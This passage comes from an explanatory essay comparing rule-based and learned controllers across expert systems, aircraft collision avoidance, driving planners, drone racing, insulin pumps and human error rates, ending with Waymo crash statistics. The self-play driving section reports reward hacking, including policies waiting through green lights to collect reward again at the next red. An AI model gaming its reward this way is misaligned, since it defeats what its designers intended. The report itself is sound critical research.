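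Ten years after his study, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) also questioned the idea of a stored reason. He still thought he had been right about what the rules lacked, but he no longer saw a justification as objective proof that a rule was correct. He now saw it as a design rationale, a record of what was wrong with the previous version and how people had been using it. On this view, a rationale goes out of date as circumstances change, so nobody can write a complete one in advance. He concluded that a system is a "glass box" only in relation to a community that knows how to work with it. If he were starting again, he would give students MYCIN and challenge them to find real cases that defeated it.

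### Why XCON became hard to change

MYCIN remained a research project, but the Digital Equipment Corporation put XCON, originally called R1, to practical use. The company made computers and let customers choose their own combinations of parts. XCON checked each order, added whatever was missing and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together.

In *R1: The Formative Years*, McDermott recalls that R1 had about 250 rules in its first version in April 1979 and about 750 by September. Special situations had needed twice as many rules as the basic task. Still, he found it straightforward to add knowledge once he had obtained it from the experts, because each rule specified the situations in which it applied.

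*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that after seven years XCON had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. It still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and the company was rewriting it in a new rule language.

The rate of change came from Digital, which kept changing its products, and any program that described them would have had to keep up. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, report that some of AT&T's telephone equipment changed nearly as fast, and they kept up by using a differently organized system. The increasing difficulty, however, came from how such rules run.

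XCON's language, OPS, kept all the current facts in one shared store called working memory. The program then repeated a cycle:

1. Compare every rule with working memory and collect all the rules whose conditions are met.
2. Choose one of them by a fixed policy, called conflict resolution. An important part of the policy is to prefer special cases: if one rule matches all the facts that another does and some more besides, it goes first.
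3. Carry out the chosen rule, which adds, changes or deletes facts, and start again.

Suppose the water tank from earlier had a controller of this kind. Rule A adds the note "needs water" when the level is low. Rule B opens the valve if that note is present. Rule C, written by another engineer, sounds an alarm if the note has been there for ten minutes. Someone then adds Rule D to protect the pump. It deletes the note and shuts the valve if the note is present and the pump is hot. Rule D has an extra condition, so it takes priority over Rule B whenever the pump is hot. It also keeps the alarm from sounding, because the note never lasts ten minutes. The tank can now run dry without an alarm, even though nobody has edited B or C and each of the four rules makes sense on its own.

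Engineers preparing for the Hubble Space Telescope had this problem with a rule base, written in a language of the same family, that turned astronomers' requests into detailed scheduling parameters. After eight months of operation, its main author handed it over to a colleague who hardly knew it. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) explains that the order in which rules run is unknown until the program has its data. The new maintainer could easily find the rules for a given job and copy their style, but could not easily see what else a new rule would affect.

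One proposal for measuring how entangled a rule-based system is was to map its rules, drawing an arrow from one rule to another wherever the first could alter a fact that the second depends on, and then divide the number of arrows by n², where n is the number of rules. For XCON, n² is about 38 million. Most of those possible arrows would not exist, since McDermott had grouped the rules by subtask, but a maintainer has to know which ones do. Even a complete map shows only which rules might interact, because the actual interactions depend on the data.

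The second difficulty was the one Clancey found in MYCIN. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991) write in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* that large rule bases are hard to understand and modify because nobody has properly specified what each rule is for.

Flight software and most other rule-based controllers avoid part of this trouble because ordinary code runs in an order the programmer chose, with no conflict-resolution policy to work out. But the program's parts still share data, and it can still lack a rationale, as Boeing's MCAS did.

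### What readable rules are good for

Rules that fail to explain a whole system can still be very useful to the people who check it. Before XCON entered regular use, six experts spent two months checking its output for 50 real orders. The first order took eight hours and the later ones about an hour each. McDermott reports that they found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and that the team reran the corrected orders with the next batch. Finding a mistake in a large neural network's output does not lead to a line that someone can correct.

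Specialists can also object to a rule before it runs. At AT&T, product experts who were not programmers sat in on inspections of the configurator's code and often cleared up misunderstandings. For example, anyone who knew the equipment could check the line that limited one kind of circuit pack to seven minus the number of monitoring packs, since both kinds shared the same seven slots. Wright and colleagues credit the language they used, in which the code was mostly product descriptions with relatively few if-then rules. Their experience therefore supports readable code in general more than rule bases like XCON's.

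A third advantage is that engineers can link a written requirement to the lines of code that carry it out. If the tank's valve must be shut at one unit above the target, a reviewer can point to the line that shuts it, or notice that there isn't one. This also helps after an accident. Investigators could state in a few sentences what MCAS did, and a reviewer with the same description could have objected before the aircraft flew.

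These benefits depend on someone competent reading the rules, and on the relevant part being small enough to read.

### Do people understand simple models better?

A readable model does not have to be handwritten. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that people should train models simple enough to understand, instead of training opaque ones and explaining them afterwards.

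Her first argument is about whether a simpler model can faithfully explain an opaque one. If the two always agreed, nobody would need the opaque model. If they agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user doesn't know which those are. Her second argument is that opaque models are often unnecessary. She finds that simple models are usually about as accurate as complicated ones on tables of meaningful quantities, such as age or blood pressure. She suggests this is because when many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

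Her best-known example is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. An algorithm produced a list of three rules based on age, sex and number of previous offenses. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts that can draw on more than 130 factors.

The first argument is weaker than it seems, because an explanation can be exact for one decision without replacing the whole model. A ReLU network, for example, follows a single linear formula within each of its regions. The second argument is an empirical claim, and Rudin makes it most confidently for data whose columns are already meaningful. A controller that reads a dozen sensors may well qualify, but one that steers from raw camera images is a much harder case. A model that is interpretable in her sense also provides a trace but no rationale. The three rules don't include a reason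 why young men are arrested more often, just as MYCIN's rule omits the effect on teeth that justifies it.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether simplicity helps people in practice, in a series of experiments with 3,800 participants in total. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two features or eight. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its output. The models made practically the same predictions, so any difference between groups had to come from how the model was presented. In the main task, participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate.

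Participants who saw the formula with two features were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they were no more inclined to follow the model when it was right. The model priced some odd apartments far too high, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula were worse at noticing and correcting these errors than people who could not. The researchers' likely explanation is information overload, meaning that participants busy with the formula paid less attention to the apartment.

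This result is a problem for the argument that readable models help human supervisors catch mistakes. However, the participants were members of the public recruited online, without the expertise or time of the six engineers who checked XCON's orders. The study is better evidence about supervising a model case by case than about reviewing one before use.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, studied what makes a set of rules hard to use. They recruited 150 people for each of six experiments and gave them made-up rules for choosing meals or medicines for aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to work out what the rules recommended, check a recommendation, or say whether it would change if one of the facts did. Complexity mostly made people slower rather than less accurate. Additional lines slowed them down,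 but the largest and most consistent delays came from new concepts, which were terms defined in one rule and used in others. MYCIN's chains of reasoning, from stain to category to identity, consist of such terms.

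## Which performs better when both do the same job?

Airliner software and camera networks do different jobs, so comparing their records doesn't show whether people or algorithms produce better controllers. A fair comparison requires giving both kinds of controller the same task and the same information, and using a carefully designed rule-based controller. Researchers have come close to this in aircraft collision avoidance, simulated driving, drone racing and insulin dosing.

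### Keeping aircraft apart

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, as a backup in case air traffic control and pilots watching for traffic fail to keep aircraft apart. TCAS tracks the transponders of nearby aircraft, projects each one's path in a straight line, and applies many hand-written rules to decide whether to advise the pilot to climb, descend or level off.

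TCAS is a strong baseline because it was developed over several decades (*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, 2012). But its rules had become hard to revise. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010) reports that engineers had tuned the parameters to varying extents and that the justification for some rules had been lost. Version 7.1 took nearly six years, although it made only a few changes (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, 2013).

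The planned successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table of numbers. Its designers produced and used the table as follows.

1. They described, with probabilities, how the aircraft might move next and how pilots might respond to advice.
2. They assigned costs. A near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, costs a great deal. An alert costs much less, and so does strengthening or reversing earlier advice.
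3. A computer calculated the expected cost of each possible piece of advice in each situation, working backwards from the moment the aircraft pass each other. This method is called dynamic programming.
4. In flight, the system estimates the situation once a second and uses the table to find the advice with the lowest expected cost. Because sensors are imperfect, the estimate is a set of possible situations with weights, rather than a single one.

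The calculation in the third step is

expected cost of advice = immediate cost + average, over the possible next situations, of the lowest expected cost from there

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a near collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 5. If an alert would cut the chance of a near collision from 1% to 0.1%, the average penalty is 10 without the alert and 5 + 1 = 6 with it, so alerting is better. If the chance without an alert is only 0.3%, the average penalty without one is 3, which is less than the 5 for the alert alone, so not alerting is better.

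ACAS X is therefore optimized but not learned. Nobody fitted the table to examples of good advice. An algorithm derived it from a model and a set of costs that people chose, much like the precomputed tables of model predictive control. (Researchers have since trained neural networks to stand in for such a table, and have tried to prove that the networks are safe.)

Holland and colleagues ran TCAS and ACAS X through millions of simulated encounters, drawn from a statistical model of nine months of American radar data. Both systems were tested with the same flight paths, sensor errors and pilot reactions. The usual measure is the risk ratio, the chance of a near collision with the system divided by the chance without it. It was 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for ACAS X, a reduction of 59%. ACAS X also caused half as many near collisions in encounters that would otherwise have ended safely.

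They also replayed more than 100,000 real encounters near busy airports. ACAS X gave about half as many alerts as TCAS (the reduction is 59% in the paper's abstract and 50% in its results section) and 28% fewer disruptive alerts that make a pilot climb or descend. Unnecessary alerts can also affect safety. Smith (2013), in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling*, notes that TCAS alerts so often on approaches to parallel runways that pilots often switch off its advice there.

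Engineers needed nine rounds over fifteen months to reach this balance. The first three versions of the table gave fewer alerts than TCAS but more disruptive ones. In each round, the engineers studied the results, adjusted the penalties used to compute the table, and computed it again, so much of the human effort had moved from writing rules to setting penalties.

These results come from simulations by the system's developers, and they depend on how pilots are modeled. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer point out that earlier work optimized the advice for pilots who respond to every alert in the same predictable way, and that the advice can be less safe when real pilots respond differently. Their model includes variation in pilot responses to make the advice more robust. Katz (2025) reports that regulators have since accepted ACAS X.

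### Driving planners since 2023

In a self-driving car, the planner is the part that chooses a path and speed for the next few seconds. The nuPlan benchmark tests planners in 15-second scenes that a simulator builds from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. A planner scores from 0 to 100 for progress, comfort, obeying the speed limit and keeping clear of other cars, but causing a collision usually reduces the score for that scene to zero. In non-reactive tests the other cars repeat their recorded movements. In reactive tests they follow a formula from 2000 called the Intelligent Driver Model:

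acceleration = a × (1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (d / s)²)

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ is its target speed, s is the gap to the car ahead, d is the gap it should keep, and a and δ are constants. The car stops accelerating when it reaches its target speed or when the gap shrinks to d.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) also used this formula to drive the test car in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, and it beat every learned planner they tried. They then built an improved version, PDM-Closed. It combines five target speeds with three positions in the lane, simulates the resulting 15 plans for four seconds each, scores them and follows the best. If even the best plan leads to a collision within two seconds, the car brakes hard.

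The learned planners were better at predicting what the human driver had done. A small network called PDM-Open scored 86 for prediction, against 42 for PDM-Closed, but only about 50 when it had to drive. Its small errors accumulated until the car left the road, a typical problem when a planner trained by imitation controls the car.

The rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, was very well tuned, perhaps too closely to this benchmark, because it scores its plans with a formula that closely resembles the benchmark's own. It also can't change lanes, but that lowers its score only slightly on this test. Every planner was given a detailed map and the exact positions of the other cars.

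Learned planners have improved a great deal since. *Diffusion Planner*, from *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025), generates a path by gradually removing noise from a random one, and is designed to work without rule-based corrections. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning with a simple reward for completing the route. Gigaflow (2025) learned entirely from self-play, in which many simulated cars practice driving among one another. Newer learned planners include *CarPLAN* (2026) and Intent2Drive, which takes account of passengers' wishes (*Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?*, 2026). *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026), which combines rules and learning, has the highest scores of those below. All the results are for the same 1,118 scenes.

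| Planner | Kind | Non-reactive traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCNN, best learned planner in the 2023 comparison | learned | 73 | 72 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | rules | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Diffusion Planner | learned | 89.9 | 82.8 |
| CaRL | learned | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| Gigaflow | learned | not given | 93.8 |
| CarPLAN | learned | 91.4 | 84.6 |
| Intent2Drive | learned | 93.0 | 84.1 |
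| Diffusion Planner with refinement | learned and rules | 94.3 | 92.9 |
| Mosaic | learned and rules | 95.6 | 94.2 |

The 2023 result no longer holds in general. Intent2Drive slightly outscores PDM-Closed in non-reactive traffic, and Gigaflow does so in reactive traffic. But most learned planners lose about seven to nine points when the other cars react, and *GRID-Planner* (2026), one of the newest, scores only 82.6 in reactive traffic. CaRL loses less than one point, probably largely because it learned by reinforcement rather than imitation.

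Gigaflow's success is hard to check because its code is not public. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained planners in a similar way and fell short of it on two other benchmarks. They traced part of the gap to reward hacking at traffic lights, where the policy collected reward in a way its designers had not intended. Their reward also gave the policy no incentive to stop at stop signs. A reward can be as badly specified as a rule, since people write both. Jaeger and colleagues found a similar fault in an older reward function, which rewarded a car for standing still at a red light. Some policies learned to wait through the green light so that they would be rewarded again at the next red.

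### How much depends on the test?

PDM-Closed drops to 75.2 in reactive traffic on a harder set of nuPlan scenes, but this is weak evidence for learned planners because researchers chose those scenes for PDM-Closed's poor performance in them. *RAD-LAD* (2026) describes a purely rule-based planner that can also change lanes and return to its route, and this planner scores 80.5. The learned Diffusion Planner scores 69.2 without rule-based refinement. Many of the hard scenes seem to have required a maneuver that PDM-Closed lacked, rather than a different kind of planner.

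The simulated traffic also affects the results. In reactive tests, the other cars run the same formula that PDM-Closed is built on. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with cars controlled by a network trained on real traffic. On the hard scenes, PDM-Closed's score fell from 75.2 to 67.3, while that of the learned planner PlanTF rose from 60.3 to 73.4. This is good evidence that the original traffic gave the rule-based planner an advantage, although the hard scenes are a poor test of PDM-Closed.

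*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) finds the opposite bias in some scoring rules, which compare a car with the recorded human drive and so penalize planners that do not imitate people, however well they drive. A gap of one or two points on nuPlan is therefore weak evidence for either side.

Perfect knowledge of the other cars is a bigger departure from real driving. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) removed it by using UniAD, a neural network that turns camera images into a driving plan. The paper kept UniAD's perception unchanged and replaced only its learned planner, trying sixteen textbook planners in turn. It tested them in HUGSIM, which renders realistic camera images, without tuning any of them for the simulator.

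Nine of the textbook planners scored higher than UniAD's own planner, and seven scored lower. The best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. Picking the best of sixteen after seeing the scores somewhat overstates the advantage of rules, but a second planner with a similar design gained nearly as much. One learned system, WA-JEPA, scored higher than all of them on the same scenes, at 44.9.

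UniAD's planner hit a stationary car in 31 of 80 scenes, and the best textbook planner did so in 13. Textbook planners are designed for this sort of case, because they treat a detected car as an obstacle and search for a path around it. When another car steered straight at the test car, the textbook planner did no better than UniAD's, because it relied on UniAD's forecasts, which did not predict the turn. Look also found 31 runs in which UniAD's planner crashed but the textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so UniAD's planner must have been at fault. In another 131 runs both planners hit a car, and the experiment cannot show whether better perception would have prevented those crashes.

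### Racing drones

In autonomous drone racing, a small four-rotor aircraft has to fly through a series of gates as fast as possible. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared a neural network trained by reinforcement learning with two of the best existing methods, both forms of optimal control, which computes the drone's actions from a mathematical model of its flight. Trajectory tracking takes hours to plan the fastest possible path and then follows it. Contouring control balances speed against staying close to a simpler path, and recalculates during the flight. A human expert has to tune contouring control at the track.

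All three started from the same simple model of the drone. The researchers tested them in simulation from 50 random starting positions, first with roughly that model and then with a more realistic one. Finally, they flew a real drone.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 44% finished, 4.92 s | 76% finished, 5.03 s | 100% finished, 5.14 s |
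| Realistic model | 0% finished | 20% finished, 5.34 s | 100% finished, 5.26 s |
| Real drone | 0% finished | 50% finished, 5.54 s | 85% finished, 5.35 s |

In the first test, trajectory tracking had the fastest average lap but completed fewer than half of its runs. A path that uses all the available thrust leaves none for correcting errors, so a small deviation can cause a crash.

Reinforcement learning's advantage in drone racing came from using a better goal, not from being a better way of finding solutions. Song and colleagues tested this by giving it the same goal as trajectory tracking, which was to stay close to the planned path. The network followed the path less accurately than model predictive control and failed once the drone's flight no longer matched the model. When they rewarded it for progress through the gates instead, it passed nearer the middle of each gate and coped with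 the realistic model. Optimal control usually needs a path to follow, whereas reinforcement learning can optimize directly for what the race requires.

The network also beat three professional human pilots. But the older method, trajectory tracking, is a good option when finishing matters more than speed. In earlier work with a lower limit on thrust, it finished every real flight, with a lap time of 6.12 seconds. That is about 14% slower than the network, which finished 85% of its real flights at full speed.

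### Dosing insulin

People with type 1 diabetes can wear an artificial pancreas, which reads a glucose sensor and controls an insulin pump. According to *Closed-loop therapy*, the approved systems usually use model predictive control, PID formulas or fuzzy logic (rules that allow partial truth). Hand-designed controllers are therefore the ones with a clinical track record in this field.

*Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (University of Virginia, 2024) describes a trial at the university that compared an advanced model predictive controller with a neural network built to imitate it. Fifteen adults used each system for 20 hours while staying at a hotel. Their blood sugar was in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original controller. The network was unlikely to control glucose better, because it was designed to copy the other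 controller. But it needed only about a sixth of the computation, so it could run on the weak processor in an insulin pump. Twenty hours with each system is too short to reveal rare failures.

The researchers later made the network about 300 times smaller. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of such trials, reports that 99% of the network's small automatic doses were within 0.032 units of insulin of the original algorithm's, and that the two did not differ when blood sugar was dangerously low. Comparing them at low blood sugar is useful because a mistake would do the most harm then.

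Six adults then wore the smaller version for a week at home. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) reports that, compared with their usual treatment, average glucose fell and time in the target range rose from 63.3% to 66.4%, but time with glucose too low rose from 0.9% to 1.6%. With six participants, any of these differences could be chance. If they were real, average glucose improved, but low glucose, which is more immediately dangerous than high glucose, became more common.

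### Mixtures

Across these fields, good rules do well when people can state the goal and predict what happens next, as when a car has to follow a lane or pass a parked vehicle. Learning helped most when the hand-built model had errors that affected performance, as with a drone at full thrust. Optimization helped when there were too many trade-offs to settle by hand, as in collision-avoidance advice.

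Many of the best driving systems combine learned and rule-based methods, though combining them can have very little effect on the driving. Dauner and colleagues won the 2023 nuPlan competition with a rule-based planner whose learned component could change only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead. The simulator steered by the first two seconds alone, so the learned component improved the prediction score without affecting the driving. The combination has a larger effect in Diffusion Planner, which scores ten points higher in reactive traffic when rule-based refinement corrects its output.

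Tasks can also be divided according to what each method does well. Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, used a neural network to detect meals from glucose readings and recommend an insulin dose. The network detected 83% of meals, after about 26 minutes on average, and about one in six of its detections was false.

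At every step, Mosaic considers one path from PDM-Closed, which is rule-based, and one from FlowDrive, a learned planner that already has some rule-based corrections. A simple checker rejects any path that would cause a collision within two seconds, and a formula chooses the better of the remaining paths. If neither passes, the car makes an emergency stop. On a separate benchmark of unusual situations, Mosaic scored 54.1, while FlowDrive alone scored 44.1 and PDM-Closed alone scored 42.7. In scenes with crashed cars blocking the road, Mosaic scored 29.8, while each planner alone scored zero.

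Le Large and colleagues also took Mosaic apart to see which component did what. In the 1,118 nuPlan scenes with reactive traffic, the original PDM-Closed caused 25 collisions. With Mosaic's stricter checker and stronger brakes it caused 17, FlowDrive caused 15 and the two together caused 16. Combining the planners improved the driving score but did not make collisions any rarer than the checker had already made them. (Ten of the last 16 were unavoidable for any planner, for example because the scene began with the cars already touching.)

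Without the checker or any emergency braking, Mosaic still scored slightly higher on average than the original PDM-Closed, 92.8 against 92.2, but it caused 40 collisions instead of 25.

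## How reliable are people, and which person should a machine be compared with?

A learned controller may outperform the rules it replaces and still do worse than the person now doing the job. Checking this requires a measure of human reliability, and fields measure it differently. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation estimate the chance of an error on each task, medical researchers compare experts' opinions of the same case, and traffic researchers count crashes per mile.

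### Errors per task

The nuclear industry's best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann published as a handbook in 1983. An analyst divides a job into steps, such as reading a gauge or closing a valve, and looks up the chance of an error in each. For example, someone ticking off the items on a long written list has about a 3 in 1,000 chance of skipping any one item. The analyst then adjusts the figures for stress and other conditions and combines the results.

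THERP also covers people who check each other's work. Let p be the chance that the checker would make the same mistake if the two worked independently. Once the first person has made it, the checker's chance rises to

- (1 + 19p) / 20 if the analyst judges their dependence to be low
- (1 + p) / 2 if the analyst judges it to be high

If each person has a 0.003 probability of making a mistake, two people working independently would both make it about 9 times in a million. With high dependence, the checker misses the first person's mistake half the time, so the check only halves the error rate. Knight and Leveson also found dependence between failures in separately written programs, but they could measure it, whereas a THERP analyst has to estimate it by judgment.

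HEART, a quicker method that Williams developed in Britain in the 1980s, starts from a short list of generic tasks and multiplies the error rate for each condition that makes mistakes likelier:

chance of error = basic chance × [(m₁ − 1) × a₁ + 1] × [(m₂ − 1) × a₂ + 1] × …

Here m is the condition's multiplier at full strength, and a is the analyst's judgment, from 0 to 1, of how strongly the condition applies. Suppose a routine task has a basic chance of error of 0.003, and the multipliers are 11 for shortage of time and 3 for inexperience. An analyst who sets a at 0.4 for shortage of time and 0.5 for inexperience gets 0.003 × 5 × 2, or 3%. A more pessimistic analyst who sets them at 0.8 and 1 gets 8%.

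Both methods are based on little data. Swain and Guttmann had few counts of real errors from power plants and filled many of the gaps with their own judgment. In a 1997 test, Kirwan and colleagues gave 30 analysts 30 tasks with known error rates and had them use THERP, HEART or a third method. About 72% of the estimates were within a factor of 10 of the true rate, and 38% within a factor of 3. A safety integrity level spans a factor of 10, so an estimate can easily put a person in the wrong level.

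These estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that a trained person following a procedure makes a mistake between once in 100 and once in 1,000 steps. People do much worse in unfamiliar emergencies. In HEART, the generic task with the highest error rate, 55%, is unfamiliar work done at speed with no real idea of the consequences. Analysts in the chemical industry commonly assume that an operator will fail to respond correctly to one alarm in ten.

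In aviation, designers often assume that a person will respond in a certain way instead of estimating the probability. Boeing's analysis of MCAS relied on pilots countering an unwanted movement of the tail within about four seconds. In 2020, a US House committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

### Experts and formulas

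When researchers have no quick way to tell who is right, they can still measure whether experts agree. Elmore and colleagues (2015) had 115 American pathologists diagnose breast biopsies and compared their answers with the consensus of a panel of specialists. The pathologists matched the consensus 75% of the time overall and 96% of the time for invasive cancer, but only 48% of the time for atypia, abnormal cells that are not cancer. When some of the pathologists saw the same slides again at least nine months later, they repeated their own diagnosis of atypia in only about half the cases.

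The psychologist Paul Meehl asked in a 1954 book whether a trained clinician or a simple formula makes better predictions about people, such as whether a patient will recover or a prisoner will reoffend. He found about 20 studies, and the formula did at least as well in nearly all of them. Grove and colleagues made the same comparison in 2000 with 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas and other fixed procedures were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the clinicians were clearly better in 6% to 16%. The formulas kept their advantage over experienced clinicians, and clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviewed the patient.

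Part of the explanation is consistency. In 1970 Goldberg fitted a formula to the judgments of each of 29 clinical psychologists, who had assessed 861 patients from their personality test results. Most of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated, because a formula always gives the same answer to the same case. A network trained on an operator's logs could outperform the operator for the same reason, at least in situations that the logs cover.

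Grove's result supports fixed procedures in general, whether a person wrote them or an algorithm fitted them to data, so it doesn't favor hand-written rules over learned ones. It also concerns familiar kinds of cases. In Meehl's counterexample, a formula predicts whether a professor will go to the movies tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who learns this should ignore the formula. A person may notice such a fact even when nobody has made it an input, which is much of the case for keeping human operators.

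MYCIN's builders ran a similar comparison, which Yu and colleagues published in 1979. They collected ten treatment plans for each of ten patients with meningitis. The plans came from MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, three less senior people and the doctors who had treated the patient. Eight outside specialists then rated the plans without knowing that any came from a computer. The raters found MYCIN's plans acceptable 65% of the time, compared with between 42.5% and 62.5% for the five faculty specialists and 30% for a medical student.

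With only ten cases, MYCIN's narrow lead over the best specialist could be due to chance. The comparison does show that MYCIN performed about as well as the specialists, and that outside experts rejected more than a third of even the top scorer's plans. MYCIN would have looked mediocre if Yu and colleagues had compared it with perfect agreement instead of with specialists.

### Waymo's cars and human drivers

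Driving offers much better data than nuclear control rooms, because people drive so many miles and police record millions of crashes. The most careful independent comparison with a driverless fleet comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization that American insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied Waymo's taxis, which run with nobody at the wheel, in *Rise of the machines*.

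Their main difficulty was deciding what to count as a crash. During the study period, companies had to report almost any contact involving an automated car to the federal government. But according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), human drivers fail to report around half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries. Teoh and colleagues therefore worked through the companies' reports from July 2021 to December 2024 as follows.

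1. They merged duplicates, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents.
2. They removed incidents that happened off public roads, involved a person driving or were not really crashes, along with two that lacked a description. This left 736.
3. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. For 159 of them the answer was yes or maybe.
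4. They kept the 64 that involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

The human crash data come from police records for the same areas and years. They exclude freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use. The table gives crashes per million miles.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
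| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The human drivers covered about 222 billion miles. At their rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year on such streets would be in a police-reported crash about once every 20 years.

Austin's result means very little because Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there. It had two crashes, and human drivers would have had 1.9 on average over the same distance.

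Waymo's cars had 0.28 crashes with injuries per million miles, 81% below the human rate of 1.49. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also rear-ended 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance because there were only 13 such crashes. Nobody died in a Waymo crash during the study's 50 million miles, but human drivers would have been in only about one fatal crash over that distance, so it is far too short to support a claim about deaths.

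Waymo's own figures covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% rarer, at about 3 instead of the 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance. In Austin, after 21 million miles, Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 84% below the rate for human drivers.

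No other operator's record can be compared with Waymo's, because, as Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* notes, Waymo is the only major robotaxi company to publish its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless crashes that warranted a police report at Cruise, a General Motors company that has since closed its robotaxi service, and 10 crashes at Zoox across all modes of operation. Without the mileage, these counts can't be converted into crash rates.

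### Choices that change the result

In the IIHS result, whether Waymo's driverless cars look safer or more dangerous than human drivers depends on the third step of the sorting. Before that step, the cars had 372 reported incidents, or 7.4 per million miles, which would make them look almost twice as dangerous. Counting only the 25 crashes the researchers were sure a person would have reported lowers the rate to 0.5, or 88% below the human rate. The published 68% reduction includes the doubtful cases, so it is biased against Waymo. Police were involved in 68% of the incidents the researchers judged clearly reportable and 16% of those they judged not reportable, which supports the sorting.

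Crash rates also depend on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Using the first would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

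Location matters even more. The next table gives injury crashes per million miles from both sources.

| City | Teoh and colleagues: Waymo | Teoh and colleagues: humans | Waymo's page: Waymo | Waymo's page: humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 0.39 | 1.73 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| San Francisco | 0.31 | 1.27 | 0.67 | 6.71 |

Waymo divides the human rate by 0.68 to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. This correction is enough to explain the gap between the two human rates in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but it explains only a small part of the gap in San Francisco. There, Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, and crowded streets have more crashes. Waymo also reports higher rates for its own cars than Teoh and colleagues do,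 probably because they excluded many crashes with trivial injuries. The human rate for San Francisco differs fivefold between the sources, but Waymo's rate is at least 75% lower than the human rate in both.

Neither source can match road types exactly. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. If Waymo's cars also do more of their driving on slow streets, that would help explain why so few of their crashes cause injuries.

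Waymo's cars are also newer than most, and newer cars have better brakes and safety features. To test how much this matters, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo reports 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so vehicle age explains little of the difference.

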